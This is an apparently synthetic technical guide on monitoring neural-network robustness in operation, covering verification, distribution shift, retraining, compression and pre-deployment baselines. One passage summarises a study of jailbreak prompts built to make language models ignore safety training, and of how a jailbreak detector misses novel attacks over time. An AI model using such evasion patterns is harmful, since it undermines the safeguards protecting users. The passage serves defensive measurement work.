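# Monitoring the Robustness of Neural Networks in Operation

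## What robustness means for a deployed network and how it can change

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are learned from example data. Many networks in daily use are classifiers. They take an input such as an image, a sentence or a set of sensor readings, score each class on a fixed list, and return the class with the highest score. A classifier is robust if small, irrelevant changes to the input do not change that answer. Developers usually test or prove robustness before release, on inputs they pick. Once the network is in service, the inputs drift, and the owners retrain the network, shrink it or move it to new hardware. Monitoring robustness in operation means checking whether the earlier result still holds, and re-establishing it if it does not.

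### Robustness at one input

A *perturbation* is a change to an input that should not change the network's answer, such as sensor noise or a small rotation. The *perturbation size*, epsilon or ε, is the largest perturbation the network must withstand, and it means little without a stated distance measure. Under the maximum norm, the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single number, so an ε of 0.1 lets every pixel or reading change by up to 0.1 at once. Under the Euclidean norm, the distance is the straight-line distance between the two inputs.

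A network is *locally robust* at an input x if no perturbation of x up to size ε changes its answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) writes this condition as argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where f(x) is the list of class scores and argmax is the class with the highest score. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, calls the same idea "stability" and lists it beside sensitivity, relevance and reachability.

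The *robustness radius* at x is the largest perturbation size at which the network is still locally robust there. For example, a very small classifier might compute the score 2a − b from two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and answer "class one" if the score is positive and "class two" otherwise. When the answer is "class one", the most damaging perturbation of size ε in the maximum norm lowers a by ε and raises b by ε, which lowers the score by 3ε. The answer therefore holds as long as the score is greater than 3ε, so the radius is the score divided by 3.

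At the input (0.5, 0.2) the score is 0.8 and the radius 0.27. At (0.3, 0.4) the score is 0.2 and the radius 0.07. With ε at 0.1, the classifier is locally robust at the first input and not at the second. (In the Euclidean norm the divisor is √5, about 2.24, and the radii come out at 0.36 and 0.09.)

The 3 in this example is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a score can change as the input moves. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) applies the same test to real networks, using the Euclidean norm. An input passes if the highest score exceeds every other score by more than the constant times ε. The check takes milliseconds. The constant is exact for a linear score, but for a deep network a single constant has to cover the steepest region of the whole function, so the test underestimates the radius for most inputs.

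A tighter estimate of the radius takes much more computation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, a binary search in which a verification tool checks one candidate radius at a time. A proof of robustness raises the lower bound on the radius, and an input that violates robustness lowers the upper bound. The search continues until the two bounds are close enough. In a test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with a small network and a precision of 0.001, the standard version finished within the time limit on 160 images. This procedure is therefore not a practical way to compute exact radii for live traffic.

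A perturbation can be a change of wording rather than a little noise on each number. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of this kind. Its designers generate rewordings of a sentence that keep the meaning, turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and find the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The network must give the same answer everywhere in the box. The box replaces ε in the definition of local robustness, which is otherwise unchanged.

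### From one input to many

A local robustness result covers one input and the inputs near it. In an example from ISO/IEC, a proof may establish that an image of a car keeps the label "car" under every rotation within 5 degrees, but that proof guarantees nothing about the next image in the dataset. *Global robustness* is a guarantee over all possible inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as a different kind of property because it relates several runs of the network to each other and has no single reference input.

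No useful classifier can be locally robust at every input. Any network that gives two different answers on a connected input space has a border between them, and inputs close to that border have a radius close to zero. In the example, the border is the line b = 2a, where the score is zero. Usable global definitions therefore either allow for inputs near the border or cover only a region away from it.

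*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers seldom care about a single ε-ball (the set of inputs within ε of a given input) and would like to understand all the relevant ones. In practice, most people settle for the *robust fraction*, the share of a sample of inputs at which the network is locally robust at ε. How well this fraction measures overall robustness depends on how well the sample represents the relevant inputs.

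### What a verifier can return

*Formal verification* is a mathematical check that ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. For local robustness, the verifier looks for an input within ε of x that gets a different answer. Most current tools use branch and bound. They compute guaranteed limits on the values inside the network. If those limits are too loose to give an answer, the tools split the problem into cases, typically by whether a given neuron is active, and compute new limits for each case. If every case rules out a violation, the result is a proof. If the tools find a violating input, the search stops.

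All three outcomes are possible in the small example, with ε at 0.1. At (0.5, 0.2) the score cannot fall below 0.5, which proves that the classifier is robust there. At (0.3, 0.4) the perturbed input (0.2, 0.5) has a score of −0.1, which is a counterexample. At (0.3, 0.25), where the score is 0.35, a crude tool that uses 4 instead of the true constant 3 reaches no conclusion. It subtracts 0.4 and gets a negative number, although the true worst case is 0.05 and the classifier is robust there. An inconclusive result therefore does not mean that the classifier is not robust. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) explains that when the verifier Marabou reaches no conclusion on a real network, the cause is a timeout or activation functions that it cannot resolve completely.

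The annual competition for these tools scores a wrong result far below an inconclusive one. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an inconclusive result earns 0, and a wrong result loses 150.

When a verifier times out on some inputs, the robust fraction is known only to within a range, which is often left out of reports. If a verifier proves robustness at 70 of 100 inputs, finds counterexamples at 20 and times out on 10, the robust fraction of that sample lies between 0.70 and 0.80. Someone who records 0.70 before release and later repeats the check with a shorter time limit will see an apparent fall in robustness, because the verifier times out on more inputs.

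### The domain of operation

Robustness results apply to particular inputs, so someone has to specify the network's intended inputs. The *domain of operation* is the set of inputs the network receives in use, described by bounded attributes. ISO/IEC illustrate this with face capture, where an engineer can check each limit. The face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels, detection typically needs more than 70% of it to be visible, and performance degrades once the view moves above 30 degrees or below 20 degrees from straight on.

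The *verified domain* is the part of the input space for which someone established robustness before release. It is often much smaller than the domain of operation. If the developers verified 100 test images, the verified domain is 100 small balls, and almost no operational input will land in any of them. For the toy classifier, a short calculation can verify a whole box of inputs, with a from 0.4 to 1 and b from 0 to 0.4. The lowest score in the box is 0.4, at the corner (0.4, 0.4), so the radius is at least 0.13 and the classifier is robust at ε = 0.1 everywhere in the box.

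### Accuracy and robustness come apart

Suppose the sensors age after release, so that a reads 0.2 too low and b reads 0.2 too high. The table shows four inputs whose true class is class one, with the same weights throughout.

| Input before release | Radius | Same case in service | Radius | Inside the verified box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.27 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.07 | no |
| (0.45, 0.2) | 0.23 | (0.25, 0.4) | 0.03 | no |
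| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.50 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.30 | yes |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.47 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.27 | no |

Every score is still positive, so accuracy stays at 100%, but the robust fraction at ε = 0.1 has dropped from 1 to 0.5. A team that monitors only accuracy will not notice this drop until ordinary noise starts to make the classifier misclassify the first two cases. The input in the last row has left the verified box, so the proof no longer applies to it, yet the classifier is still robust there by a comfortable margin. Leaving the verified domain therefore does not by itself show that robustness has been lost.

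A classifier can also be robust but wrong. If the correct answer for (0.5, 0.2) becomes class two, the classifier is wrong there but still has a robustness radius of 0.27. Local robustness compares the network's answer at an input with its answers nearby, without using the correct label. This is useful in operation, where correct labels tend to arrive late or never, but it also means that a robust fraction cannot replace accuracy. Murray's *verified robust accuracy*, which combines the two, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also pass the robustness check.

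Real networks can also have similar accuracy but different robustness. Le and Cao trained ten networks on handwritten digits, identical except for the random seed, and stopped training each at about the same accuracy. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. The verifier proved robustness at ε = 0.007 for an average of 54.3% of 100 test inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On images of frost on Mars, the standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and at most 11.8 points for the share of inputs proved robust. The experiment was small, and the verifier had five minutes per input, so some of the spread may reflect how easy each network is to verify. Even so, equal accuracy is poor evidence of equal robustness, and someone who retrains a network and checks only that its accuracy has recovered can miss a change in robustness.

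### When the inputs change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data the network was built and tested on and the data it now receives. Researchers distinguish three kinds, which affect robustness differently.

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs change, but the correct answer for any given input does not. The ageing sensors are meant as a case of this. So is a camera network that meets its first winter.
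- *Label shift*: the classes occur in new proportions, while the inputs within each class look as they did before. During an epidemic, a diagnostic network receives far more scans from sick patients.
- *Concept shift*: the correct answer for the same input changes. A bank revises its definition of fraud, and a transaction that was acceptable last year no longer is.

Covariate shift can move inputs towards the border between classes, as in the table, or away from it. Label shift changes the robust fraction only if the classes differ in robustness. With a robust fraction of 0.9 in class one and 0.6 in class two, an even mix gives 0.75 and a mix of one to four gives 0.66, although nothing has changed within either class. Pure concept shift lowers accuracy without changing any radius, so a robustness monitor will not detect it.

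The distribution of inputs can shift while every input stays within the domain. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft companion standard on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025), describes a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used where 80% are male. The designers had planned for each of these recordings, but the observed performance can still differ. Range checks on single inputs will not catch this shift, so detecting it requires comparing whole samples.

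Data rarely stays the same, but most shifts are harmless. A *harmful shift* pushes a chosen measure of loss past its agreed limit. For example, the ageing sensors raised the share of inputs without local robustness from 0 to 50%, which is a harmful shift if that share is the chosen measure and the limit is 10%.

### When the network changes

The second source of change is the network itself. *Fine-tuning* is further training on new data. Suppose it changes the score from 2a − b to 2a − 3b. All four original inputs are still classified as class one, so accuracy is again perfect. The divisor is now 5, and the radius at (0.5, 0.2) falls from 0.27 to 0.08. Two of the four inputs lose local robustness at ε = 0.1, the same number as under the ageing sensors, although the inputs have not changed. The proof for the box no longer holds either, because the score at its corner (0.4, 0.4) is now −0.4.

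*Continuous learning* keeps making such changes while the network is in service, so an old robustness result does not describe the current network. The ISO/IEC draft therefore calls for robustness checks on both the earlier and the updated data. *Compression* makes a network smaller or faster by storing its weights with fewer digits or deleting some of them, with the aim of preserving its answers. People usually judge compression by accuracy, which does not measure robustness.

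Changes in hardware arithmetic are the hardest to notice. Most proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round at every step, and a different chip may round differently or add the same terms in another order. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so that an input violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers fixed a reference environment for the next competition, but Ladner and colleagues concede that numerical details of execution can still change the result in borderline cases.

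Operators of normally trained networks probably need not worry much about rounding errors. Murray searched three image classifiers for cases where rounding breaks a proved result. In 32-bit arithmetic, these cases appeared only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none of the certified test images failed at the usual perturbation sizes. In 16-bit arithmetic, the distances grew to between roughly 0.0004 and 0.009, which is more concerning. Murray then altered the digit classifier's weights to increase the rounding errors. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 images, but 24 of those passes were demonstrably false because the proof assumed exact arithmetic and did not account for rounding.

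The two sources of change also affect each other. When inputs drift, the owner retrains the network to keep up, and the old proof then fails to apply for two separate reasons, the changed inputs and the changed network.

### The order of the work

Monitoring starts before release with a *baseline*, the robustness results and thresholds against which people will compare later results. The baseline has to record ε, the distance measure, the sample, the verifier and its time limit. Without it, someone who measures a robust fraction of 0.8 in service cannot tell whether robustness has dropped sharply or has always been at that level.

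A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches the inputs, internal values or outputs of a running network and raises alarms. After an alarm, operators have to decide whether robustness has changed, because the alarm may only reflect chance variation in the sample. With 100 independently drawn inputs and a true robust fraction of 0.9, the standard error is 0.03, so chance alone could easily produce a reading of 0.87.

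If the change is real, the next step is to diagnose it before attempting any repair, because retraining suits some shifts but is the wrong response to a broken sensor. *Re-verification*, establishing robustness again after the domain or the network has changed, comes last because it usually takes the most work and its scope depends on the diagnosis. If the domain has grown but the weights are the same, the old proof still holds on the original domain and only the added region needs to be verified. If the weights have changed, the whole proof is in doubt, though stored intermediate results can save some of the effort. One example is a *state abstraction*, a stored set that contains every value a network layer can take on the verified domain.

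## Measured changes in robustness under data shift and model updates

The small classifier in the previous section lost robustness while its accuracy stayed at 100%. Researchers have measured how robustness changes in real networks, mostly with *attacks* instead of proofs. An attack is a program that searches for a perturbation of size at most ε that makes the network misclassify an input. If the attack finds one, the input is not robust, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness because the search may have missed a perturbation.

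The usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails. Attacks can miss perturbations that would fool the network, so this score is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, while verified robust accuracy is a lower bound. Most of the networks in these studies are *adversarially trained*, which means they were trained to correctly classify inputs perturbed by an attack. Ordinary networks usually score close to zero at the same perturbation sizes, so data shift or a model update can lower their scores only slightly.

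### Robustness on shifted data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the largest measurement in *OODRobustBench*, running about 60,700 attack evaluations on 706 image classifiers. They took 187 of these from published work and trained the rest. Each classifier was trained on either CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. They evaluated each one on 79 shifted test sets. Four were new or restyled versions of the original data, and the other 75 were made by applying 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five severities. The attack and ε stayed the same throughout.

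| Networks | ε | Average fall in robust accuracy | Projected ceiling on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm | 8/255 | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm | 0.5 | 20 points | 71% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm | 4/255 | 27 points | 43% |

(An ε of 8/255 lets each colour value move by 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The last column is explained below.)

Results varied widely around the averages. In the first group, fog caused a drop of 30 points, lower contrast 32, and a set of restyled images 38. Individual networks could do far worse than the average for a shift. Gaussian noise caused an average drop of 9 points, but one well-ranked network dropped 46.

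Robust accuracy counts only correctly classified images, so part of each fall in robust accuracy comes from lower accuracy. The published scores allow a rough separation of this part from the rest. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked network's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% and its robust accuracy from 70.7% to 44.4%. About 76% of the images it classified correctly withstood the attack on the original data, compared with about 58% on the shifted data. The shift therefore caused more wrong answers and also left a larger share of the correctly classified images within ε of a border between classes.

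Li and colleagues also report that more robust networks lose more under shift, and they conclude that further gains on the original data bring diminishing returns. The loss was larger in percentage points, at 26 for the top-ranked network and 18 for the lowest-ranked one in the published comparison, which fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the top-ranked network kept 63% of its robust accuracy and the lowest-ranked one kept 58%, so the finding is no reason to prefer a less robust network.

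### Predicting robustness on new data

For most shifts, robustness on the original data predicted robustness on the shifted data very well. Li and colleagues plotted one against the other for each network and fitted a straight line, which for most shifts explained more than 90% of the variation between networks. The projected ceilings in the table extend these lines to a hypothetical network with perfect robustness on the original data. They are rough because they assume that the trend continues far beyond any existing network. The slopes are more informative. For fog on ImageNet, the slope was about 0.1, so 10 extra points of robustness on clear images came with about one extra point in fog.

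An operator can use such a line only for the shift it was fitted to, and fitting it takes many networks and labelled examples of the shifted data. The fit was poor for noise, fog, contrast and some of the restyled images, and it got worse when the researchers left out the weaker networks. The networks that depart from the trend are therefore mostly the stronger ones, which people are also most likely to deploy.

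A lack of labels may be less of an obstacle. For two shifts, the researchers measured how often pairs of robust networks agreed on perturbed images, which requires no labels for the shifted data. Agreement on the original data explained 99% of the variation in agreement on the shifted data for one shift and 95% for the other.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the original data showed no clear relation to robustness on shifted data, so it is a poor basis for forecasting that robustness. CARD-Deck, a network built to cope with corrupted images, had an accuracy of 83.5% under shift, compared with 76.0% for the top-ranked robust network. But CARD-Deck's robust accuracy was only 1.0% on the original images and 0.5% on the shifted ones. A supplier may use "robust" to refer to either kind of accuracy, so a buyer has to ask which one the supplier measured.

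In an earlier and smaller study, *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind they had never seen. Both robustness under attack and certified robustness carried over to the new images, but the visual similarity between the old and new images did not predict how well. This suggests that a monitor that measures only how far the inputs have shifted is a weak guide to the loss of robustness.

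Later work has mostly examined accuracy under graded shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025) again found that accuracy on shifted images rises with accuracy on original images. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one network's advantage over another at a given severity can disappear when the shift becomes slightly stronger. A network chosen for its accuracy in light fog may therefore be the wrong choice for heavy fog. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) proposes a training method meant to make certified robustness carry over to new domains.

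### Decline over calendar time

These benchmarks use sudden shifts chosen by researchers. Data in operation usually changes gradually, and two studies from 2026 measured the effect of this over years. Both track accuracy or a similar score without perturbing the inputs, so they show how quickly a network goes out of date but not how its robustness radius changes.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, split three dated collections into time periods. For each period, they trained a network on all data through the end of that period and tested it on every period. They define *decay* as the average score on the period where training ended minus the average score on all later periods.

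The clearest results come from networks that labelled 37,921 American school portraits, taken between 1905 and 2013, as male or female. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, fell from 92.8% to about 79%. The accuracy of a small network with no image-specific design fell from 69.3% to 62.3%. Large networks trained on other data, with only a new final layer fitted to the portraits, lost 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points.

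Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the network with the best score at training time is often the least robust once deployed, but their results support a weaker claim. The convolutional network lost the most but was still about 17 points ahead on the later years. The accuracy curves cross only at the longest gaps, where every network performs close to chance. Network size may also explain some of the pattern, because the smallest versions of several network types decayed less than the larger ones.

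Among networks that predicted star ratings from product reviews, those that fitted the training years best again worsened fastest. But when networks sorted scientific abstracts by subject, all the types trained on the data lost a similar amount, 2.7 to 3.4 points. The rate of decline depends on the task as well as the network, so an owner cannot take it from someone else's study.

A fall in accuracy over time can mean that the network is out of date, or that the later data is harder for any network. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate these causes by comparing the old network with one trained on the later data. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy on data from time τ of a network trained on data from time t. Their basic measure is the ratio

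g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

capped at 1. A value of 0.9 means that the old network keeps 90% of the accuracy that a newly trained one would reach. Averaging over the following periods gives the *temporal adaptation score*.

In an example using the same kind of portraits, a network trained on those from around 1970 scored about 99% on that period and 77% on later ones. Its adaptation score was about 90%, so newly trained networks would have averaged only about 86% on the later portraits. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from harder data and 9 from the network's age, so retraining could have recovered only about 9.

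Two further measures express the comparison as a length of time. The *stability horizon* is the number of periods for which the ratio stays above a chosen limit. On satellite images, a regularly fine-tuned network lasted 5.1 years on average, but the limit was a generous 0.6, at which the network has already lost 40% of the achievable accuracy. The *drift horizon* is the point at which accumulated changes in accuracy pass a threshold. It was 6 to 7 years for all six methods, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit on adaptation. That interpretation is doubtful because they could look only six years ahead and entered a 7 whenever the threshold was never crossed. For the fine-tuned network, eight of the ten entries are 7s, so the average mostly reflects the length of the record.

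The ratio would work equally well with robust fractions instead of accuracies. Suppose the robust fraction has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60, and a network retrained on the new data reaches only 0.62. The old network's robust fraction is then 97% of the retrained network's, so retraining in the same way would recover very little. However, calculating the ratio requires training the second network first, which usually takes labelled data from the later period.

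### When people change the inputs on purpose

Some inputs drift because people are trying to evade the network. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a language model ignore its safety training, and many services run a separate classifier to catch such prompts. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts covering ten months of 2023, then trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged.

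At a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that the detector flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand, its true positive rate (the share of jailbreaks caught) fell from 99.8% to 94.5%. Misses therefore rose from 2 to 55 per thousand jailbreaks. At a looser false positive rate of 1%, the detector still caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in the final month, so the size of the measured decline depends on the false positive rate chosen.

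Weekly retraining kept the detection rate at 99.7%, even when the detector supplied its own labels after the first month. This worked because the drift was slow. When the researchers tried two types of attack absent from the dataset, the self-updating detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks. The measured speed of the decline also depends partly on the assumption that votes on a website reflect which jailbreaks people were using each day. Piet and colleagues drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by simulation, using those votes to estimate daily use.

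Malware detectors show a similar one-sided decline. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android apps collected over many years, found that detection quality fell sharply as the time between the training data and the tested apps grew, while the false positive rate stayed low and stable. An operator who monitors only false alarms would therefore miss the decline.

### Fine-tuning and retraining

The usual response to drift is to retrain the network, but that can also reduce robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robustness during fine-tuning, whereas most studies test only the finished network. They adapted a general image network to new tasks with seven fine-tuning methods, producing 231 networks. During training they repeatedly attacked the network with a small ε of 1/255.

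On Caltech256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked near 25% at about step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. The researchers attribute this to the network first using general patterns it had already learned, then learning finer patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can alter. A team that trains until accuracy stops improving will pass the peak in robust accuracy without noticing it.

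The size of the loss depended on the task and the method. Robustness stayed fairly stable as accuracy reached its final level on CIFAR-10, whose classes were covered in the network's earlier training, but fell steeply on a set of 200 bird species. Retraining every weight and retraining only the final layer both gave a worse balance between accuracy and robustness than average on all five tasks. Accuracy on restyled images instead rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. Testing a fine-tuned network on shifted images therefore cannot replace testing it against attacks.

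These figures come from moving a network to a new task, and the original network had no adversarial training, so they do not estimate how much robustness a routine monthly update would remove. Malware detection is closer to routine updating. In a three-year evaluation, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that retraining hardened detectors on new samples improved their accuracy but reduced their robustness, unless the retraining also included perturbed examples. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that developers had evaluated drift-adaptation methods only for accuracy on unperturbed inputs, so owners of such systems may never have checked for a loss of robustness.

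### Quantization and pruning

Compression here means *quantization* (fewer digits per weight) or *pruning* (fewer weights). A compressed network can pass an accuracy test and still lose robustness. Let the lead be the winning class's score minus the next highest, and suppose compression changes no lead within ε of an input by more than d. The answer at the input is guaranteed to stay the same if the lead there is greater than d. Local robustness is guaranteed to hold only if the *smallest* lead within ε is greater than d. Since the smallest lead is lower than the lead at the input, a change too small to alter the answer there can still remove local robustness.

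The small classifier from the previous section, with its score of 2a − b, shows both effects. At the input (0.3, 0.25), it is barely locally robust at ε = 0.1. Suppose a crude form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.6, so the score becomes 1.8a − 1.2b. The score at the same input is now 0.24, which is still positive, so the answer has not changed. But the lowest score within ε is now −0.06, so the classifier is no longer locally robust at that input.

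Pruning can instead appear to increase robustness. Deleting the smaller weight changes the score to 2a and increases the radius at this input from 0.12 to 0.3. The classifier is now more robust there because it ignores b, but it also assigns almost every input to class one. A higher robust fraction after compression therefore doesn't prove that the classifier has improved. Robust accuracy would reveal the problem because it counts only correct answers.

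How much robustness a real network loses when compressed depends on the network and on how coarse the compression is. Murray's rounding tests give some sense of the scale. Errors that were negligible in 32-bit arithmetic became a concern at 16 bits, and many compressed networks use 8 bits or fewer. Some verification tools can extend a proof of robustness from the original network to the compressed one. Without such a proof, the owner has to measure the robustness of both versions on the same inputs.

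### Comparing two versions input by input

An update that improves a network's average robustness can still reduce its robustness on some inputs. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) treated each of seven published, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks as a possible replacement for each of the others. They attacked all seven on the same 2,000 test images at ε = 8/255. Even when the replacement was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images went from robust to not robust.

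The table gives the counts for one such update, calculated from the published percentages. Here, an input is "robust" if the model classifies it correctly and the attack fails to make the model misclassify it.

| | Robust after | Not robust after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust before | 1,043 | 126 | 1,169 |
| Not robust before | 144 | 687 | 831 |
| Total | 1,187 | 813 | 2,000 |

Robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35% after the update, a net gain of 18 images. The update made 144 images robust but made 126 others no longer robust, and the average doesn't show these losses. The 126 images are 6.3% of the total but nearly 11% of those that were robust before. If they all showed the same kind of vehicle, the update would have made the system worse for that vehicle even though overall robust accuracy improved.

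An accuracy check would miss most of these losses of robustness. Angioni and colleagues found that very few images lost both robustness and a correct classification, so the new network still classifies nearly all of the 126 images correctly when they are unperturbed.

The same study shows that an update designed only for accuracy can greatly reduce robustness. One existing method fine-tunes the new network to keep the old network's correct answers. Across ten updates, it raised *robust error*, the share of images that are not robust, by an average of 15 percentage points compared with simply swapping in the new network. In the worst case, robust error rose from 40.65% to 84.05%, even though ordinary error, the usual measure, fell from 12.89% to 5.35%.

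Angioni and colleagues propose a method that adds perturbed images to the fine-tuning and penalises the new network for failing on those the old one withstood. It avoids the collapse, as robust error rose by only 0.29 points on average and ordinary error fell by 1.62 points. It has much less effect on individual losses, which fell by an average of 0.18 percentage points compared with a plain swap. In the update shown in the table, the number of lost images would drop from 126 to 120, and in three of the ten updates the method lost more images than the swap did. Owners should expect some losses from any update and check where they occur.

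Such a table can show false losses. An attack may have missed a weakness in the old network and found it in the new one, so both versions need the same attack with the same settings, and it helps to run a stronger attack on the images whose results changed. If a verifier proved an image robust before the update but times out on it afterwards, the image belongs in a separate "unknown" column. Le and Cao's networks showed that chance in training also affects the results, so it is impossible to tell from a single retrained network whether the new data or the random seed caused a loss.

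The comparison also needs the old result for every input. If the baseline contains only the figure 58.45%, filling in the table later will require the original images and a working copy of the old network.

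## Setting the domain, thresholds and samples before deployment

A baseline has to include the result for every input and enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement a year later. It also has to specify in advance what result would count as a loss of robustness.

The table shows a baseline for a hypothetical network that classifies metal parts on a production line as sound or defective, using about 10,000 photographs a day.

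| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Light of 400 to 800 lux, camera 45 to 55 cm from the part, four part types in equal shares |
| Perturbations | Noise of up to 4/255 on each colour value, rotation of up to 3 degrees, and the two together |
| Property | The answer stays the same |
| Result before release | Robust fraction of 0.90 |
| Thresholds | Robust fraction of at least 0.85 overall and 0.80 for each part type; random noise changes the answer on fewer than 1 part in 10,000 |
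| Reference data | 2,000 images, how and when the team collected them, and the result for each |
| Network | The exact weights, arithmetic and chip in use on the line |
| Verification | Tool, version, settings and time limit, with the stored proofs; timeouts count as not robust |
| Reassessment | Weekly, and after any change of camera, supplier or network |

### Describing the domain

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) requires a set of clearly defined attributes for the domain. It also recommends that the description be sufficient for the system to do its task, and that the training data represent what the network will receive in use. Attributes can be numerical, such as the loudness of a recording, or non-numerical, such as the words in a sentence or the links in a graph. An engineer can check inputs against a maximum sentence length, even though there are infinitely many English sentences.

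Defining the domain is much easier when each input has a meaning of its own. A collision-avoidance system for aircraft receives quantities such as distance and speed, and their valid ranges define the domain directly. For images, a rule that every pixel lies between 0 and 255 excludes nothing, so engineers instead describe the conditions under which the camera took the picture. These conditions may not be clear from the pixels, and one that can't be measured in operation is useless for monitoring, even if it describes the domain well. The production line in the example therefore needs a light meter or a reliable way to estimate the light from the image.

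Limits on single inputs miss changes in the mix of inputs. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods, 24029-3, therefore includes the expected distribution, missing values and noise in the description of the data, as well as ranges and categories. The example records the share of each part type for the same reason.

The draft classifies a changed mix of inputs inconsistently. It treats the change as a matter of *out-of-distribution robustness* (behaviour outside the intended domain), but describes robustness to distribution shift under *in-domain robustness* (behaviour under unusual conditions inside the domain). Its examples are clearer. For a recogniser of the German spoken in Germany, a bad microphone or a borrowed English word is an in-domain problem, while Austrian German is out of distribution. Users can learn from a test on Austrian speakers what to expect if they use the system in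 Austria, but the test doesn't extend the domain to Austria. ISO/IEC require the organisation to document which of the two kinds of robustness it assessed.

### Choosing the perturbations

A team can derive perturbations from the domain, for example by breaking driving conditions down into weather, lighting and road surface. It can also derive them from failures in the field. ISO/IEC recommend the first approach at the start of a project, with a justified description of each perturbation's type, variability and intensity. If developers discover a new risk later in development, they have to set a new threshold for it. Failures found in service can reasonably be treated the same way.

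Perturbations that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The draft requires testing each one alone, where possible, and in "meaningful combinations". Six perturbations make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, so the team will have to leave some combinations out. It should record which ones, because a later failure under an untested combination isn't evidence that the network has changed.

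The baseline also has to include the expected response. A classifier's answer usually must not change, whereas a temperature estimate may be allowed to change by half a degree. Some systems do not rely on the network under certain conditions. For example, a detector may recognise fog and hand control to an operator, which ISO/IEC accept as robustness by organisational means. The team then has to test the detector, and the network's own robust fraction in fog matters much less.

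### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

ISO/IEC name four properties that a team can test.

*Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. The 2023 standard allows a closed question (is the variation under this threshold?), which a check of local robustness at ε answers, or an open one (what is the largest stable domain?), which the robustness radius answers.

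*Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. In the draft, a sensitivity test checks whether the output stays within a set distance, or how much the network's confidence changes. A note to the definition in the published 2023 standard seems mistaken, because it describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. The 2022 draft of the same standard correctly described such a network as more likely to respond.

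*Relevance* is the ranking of the inputs by how much each affects the output. *Reachability* applies to networks that control a system, such as a drone, and describes whether that system can get into a given set of states in a given environment.

| Property | For the small classifier with score 2a − b | Use in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | At (0.5, 0.2) the answer holds for ε up to 0.27 | Main measure for classifiers |
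| Sensitivity | At ε = 0.1 the score moves by at most 0.3 | Main measure for numerical outputs; useful for confidence |
| Relevance | a counts twice as much as b | Diagnosis after an alarm |
| Reachability | Does not apply, as the classifier controls nothing | Mostly a check before release |

Stability suits monitoring because a program can test it on raw operational inputs, without labels, and count the failures. However, ISO/IEC advise against using stability for chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the input should change the output.

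Measuring sensitivity can reveal a change in the network that a stability check does not. When fine-tuning changed the small classifier's score to 2a − 3b, the most the score could change at ε = 0.1 rose from 0.3 to 0.5 at every input, including inputs where the answer was still locally robust.

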